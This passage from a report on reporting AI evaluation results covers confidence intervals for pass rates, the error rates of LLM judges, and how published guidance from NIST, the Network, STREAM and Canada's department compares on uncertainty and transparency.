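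1. Multiplying the percentage by the number of trials gives the count, 0.83 × 100 = 83. The result should be close to a whole number.
2. The Wilson formula gives a centre of (83 + 1.92)/(100 + 3.84) = 81.8% and a half-width of 7.3 points, so the interval runs from 74% to 89%.

The Canadian department gives the same interval. 1/√n gives a quick estimate of the widest possible margin of error, about 13 points for 60 trials and 10 points for 100. For two methods with independent samples, Newcombe's formula gives the interval for the difference between their percentages.

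Readers can often identify an unlabelled error bar by calculating the standard error from the percentage and the number of trials. For 70% of 60 independent trials, "± 6" matches one standard error and "± 12" matches a 95% margin. A bar that matches neither may show the standard deviation between repeated runs, as Bloom's error bars do.

An interval reconstructed from the percentage and the number of trials assumes independent trials and covers only sampling error. If the 60 texts answered only 12 questions, the correct interval could be as wide as 50% to 90%, but the reported numbers would be the same. Readers also can't tell from two totals how often both methods passed the same questions, which they need to know for a paired test. Nor can they work out the judge's error rates, the result at another cutoff or the number of abandoned variants.

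Readers also need to know which questions the claim covers. In NIST's comparison of 22 language models, some pairs may differ significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not across the wider population of similar questions.

### What existing guidance covers

Several groups published guidance on reporting evaluations in 2025 and 2026. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which proposes a 28-item checklist for AI developers' reports on chemical and biological risk tests. In January 2026, NIST released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026).

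These sources all recommend reporting uncertainty. The NIST draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark measures (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The Princeton comment adds that the draft suggests considering item-level results alongside the totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

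The other three documents compare as follows:

| | McCaslin and colleagues | The Network | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations |
| Judge | Base model, modifications and grading process | Scoring settings and full logs of the judge's work | Model version and prompt |
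| Human check | Whether the developer compared the judge with people or other judges | Comparison with people on a representative sample | How, and how much, people checked the automated scores |
| Choices along the way | Methods used to bring out the model's abilities | Settings tried and discarded, with separate data for tuning | Reasons for the chosen metrics and methods |

These recommendations cover much of the model report but omit details that matter for a judge's pass rate. None of the three specifically mentions the score cutoff or when the researchers fixed it. They also don't include the judge's error rates on each method separately, although unequal error rates can make one method appear better than another. The Network mentions prediction-powered inference as a way to improve reliability, but doesn't say how many human labels are enough. Statistical advice on error bars can also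 ignore the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* notes that Miller's framework treats the evaluator's labels as true.

The Network's document mainly covers capability tests. It excludes red teaming and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't cover attack success rates or Bloom's elicitation rate, even though both often depend on an LLM judge. The Canadian guidance applies more widely and warns that a judge's mistakes can skew results in one direction.

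Some of the advice needs adapting for small samples. The Network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final evaluation and using most of the rest for tuning. With 60 questions, that leaves 12 to 18 for the final evaluation. If 13 of 18 texts passed, the interval would run from about 49% to 88%. The Network calls this split a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more than the percentage, so a team with few questions should tune on a handful or write new ones.

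The Canadian department also relies on overlapping intervals when it says that scores of 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions may give no statistical reason to prefer either model. The conclusion is right, but the better reason is that a four-question lead is too small to be statistically significant in the exact paired test.

Developers' reports often left out basic items before this guidance appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. All three fell short of the same seven criteria, including those for giving an example question and for stating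 in advance what result would disprove a conclusion.

Reed and colleagues also show why a report must state the scoring rule. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

### Cost, clutter and secrecy

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers write reports under intense time pressure, and argue that a standard template makes the work faster. The Canadian department warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming or limit innovation, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that the Network reached no agreement on how flexible templates should be. The Network also leaves open what evaluators with small budgets should do first.

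In the invented comparison, the team already has the prompts, settings and scores, so most of the table adds almost no expense. Human labels would add more. At the earlier price of $5 per judgment, 40 labels cost $200, compared with about $1 for the 120 judge calls. A team that can't afford them can state that nobody checked the judge and limit its claim to the judge's verdicts.

Repeated runs are also expensive. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times, want them to be a basic requirement, while the NIST draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Whether repeated runs are worth the money depends on the claim. They show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time, but a team that only wants a more precise overall pass rate should spend the money on new questions.

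Long reports can hide the main result, so UK AISI recommends headline findings that non-specialists can understand, with the technical detail still available. The team can put the two-sentence summary in its abstract and the table in an appendix. If the abstract gives the bare claim instead, many readers will never see the intervals.

Some details, such as working attack prompts, are unsafe to publish, and public test questions can end up in the training data of later models. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent third party and including its statement in the report. The counts, intervals and judge's error rates rarely reveal anything dangerous, so they seldom need to be withheld.
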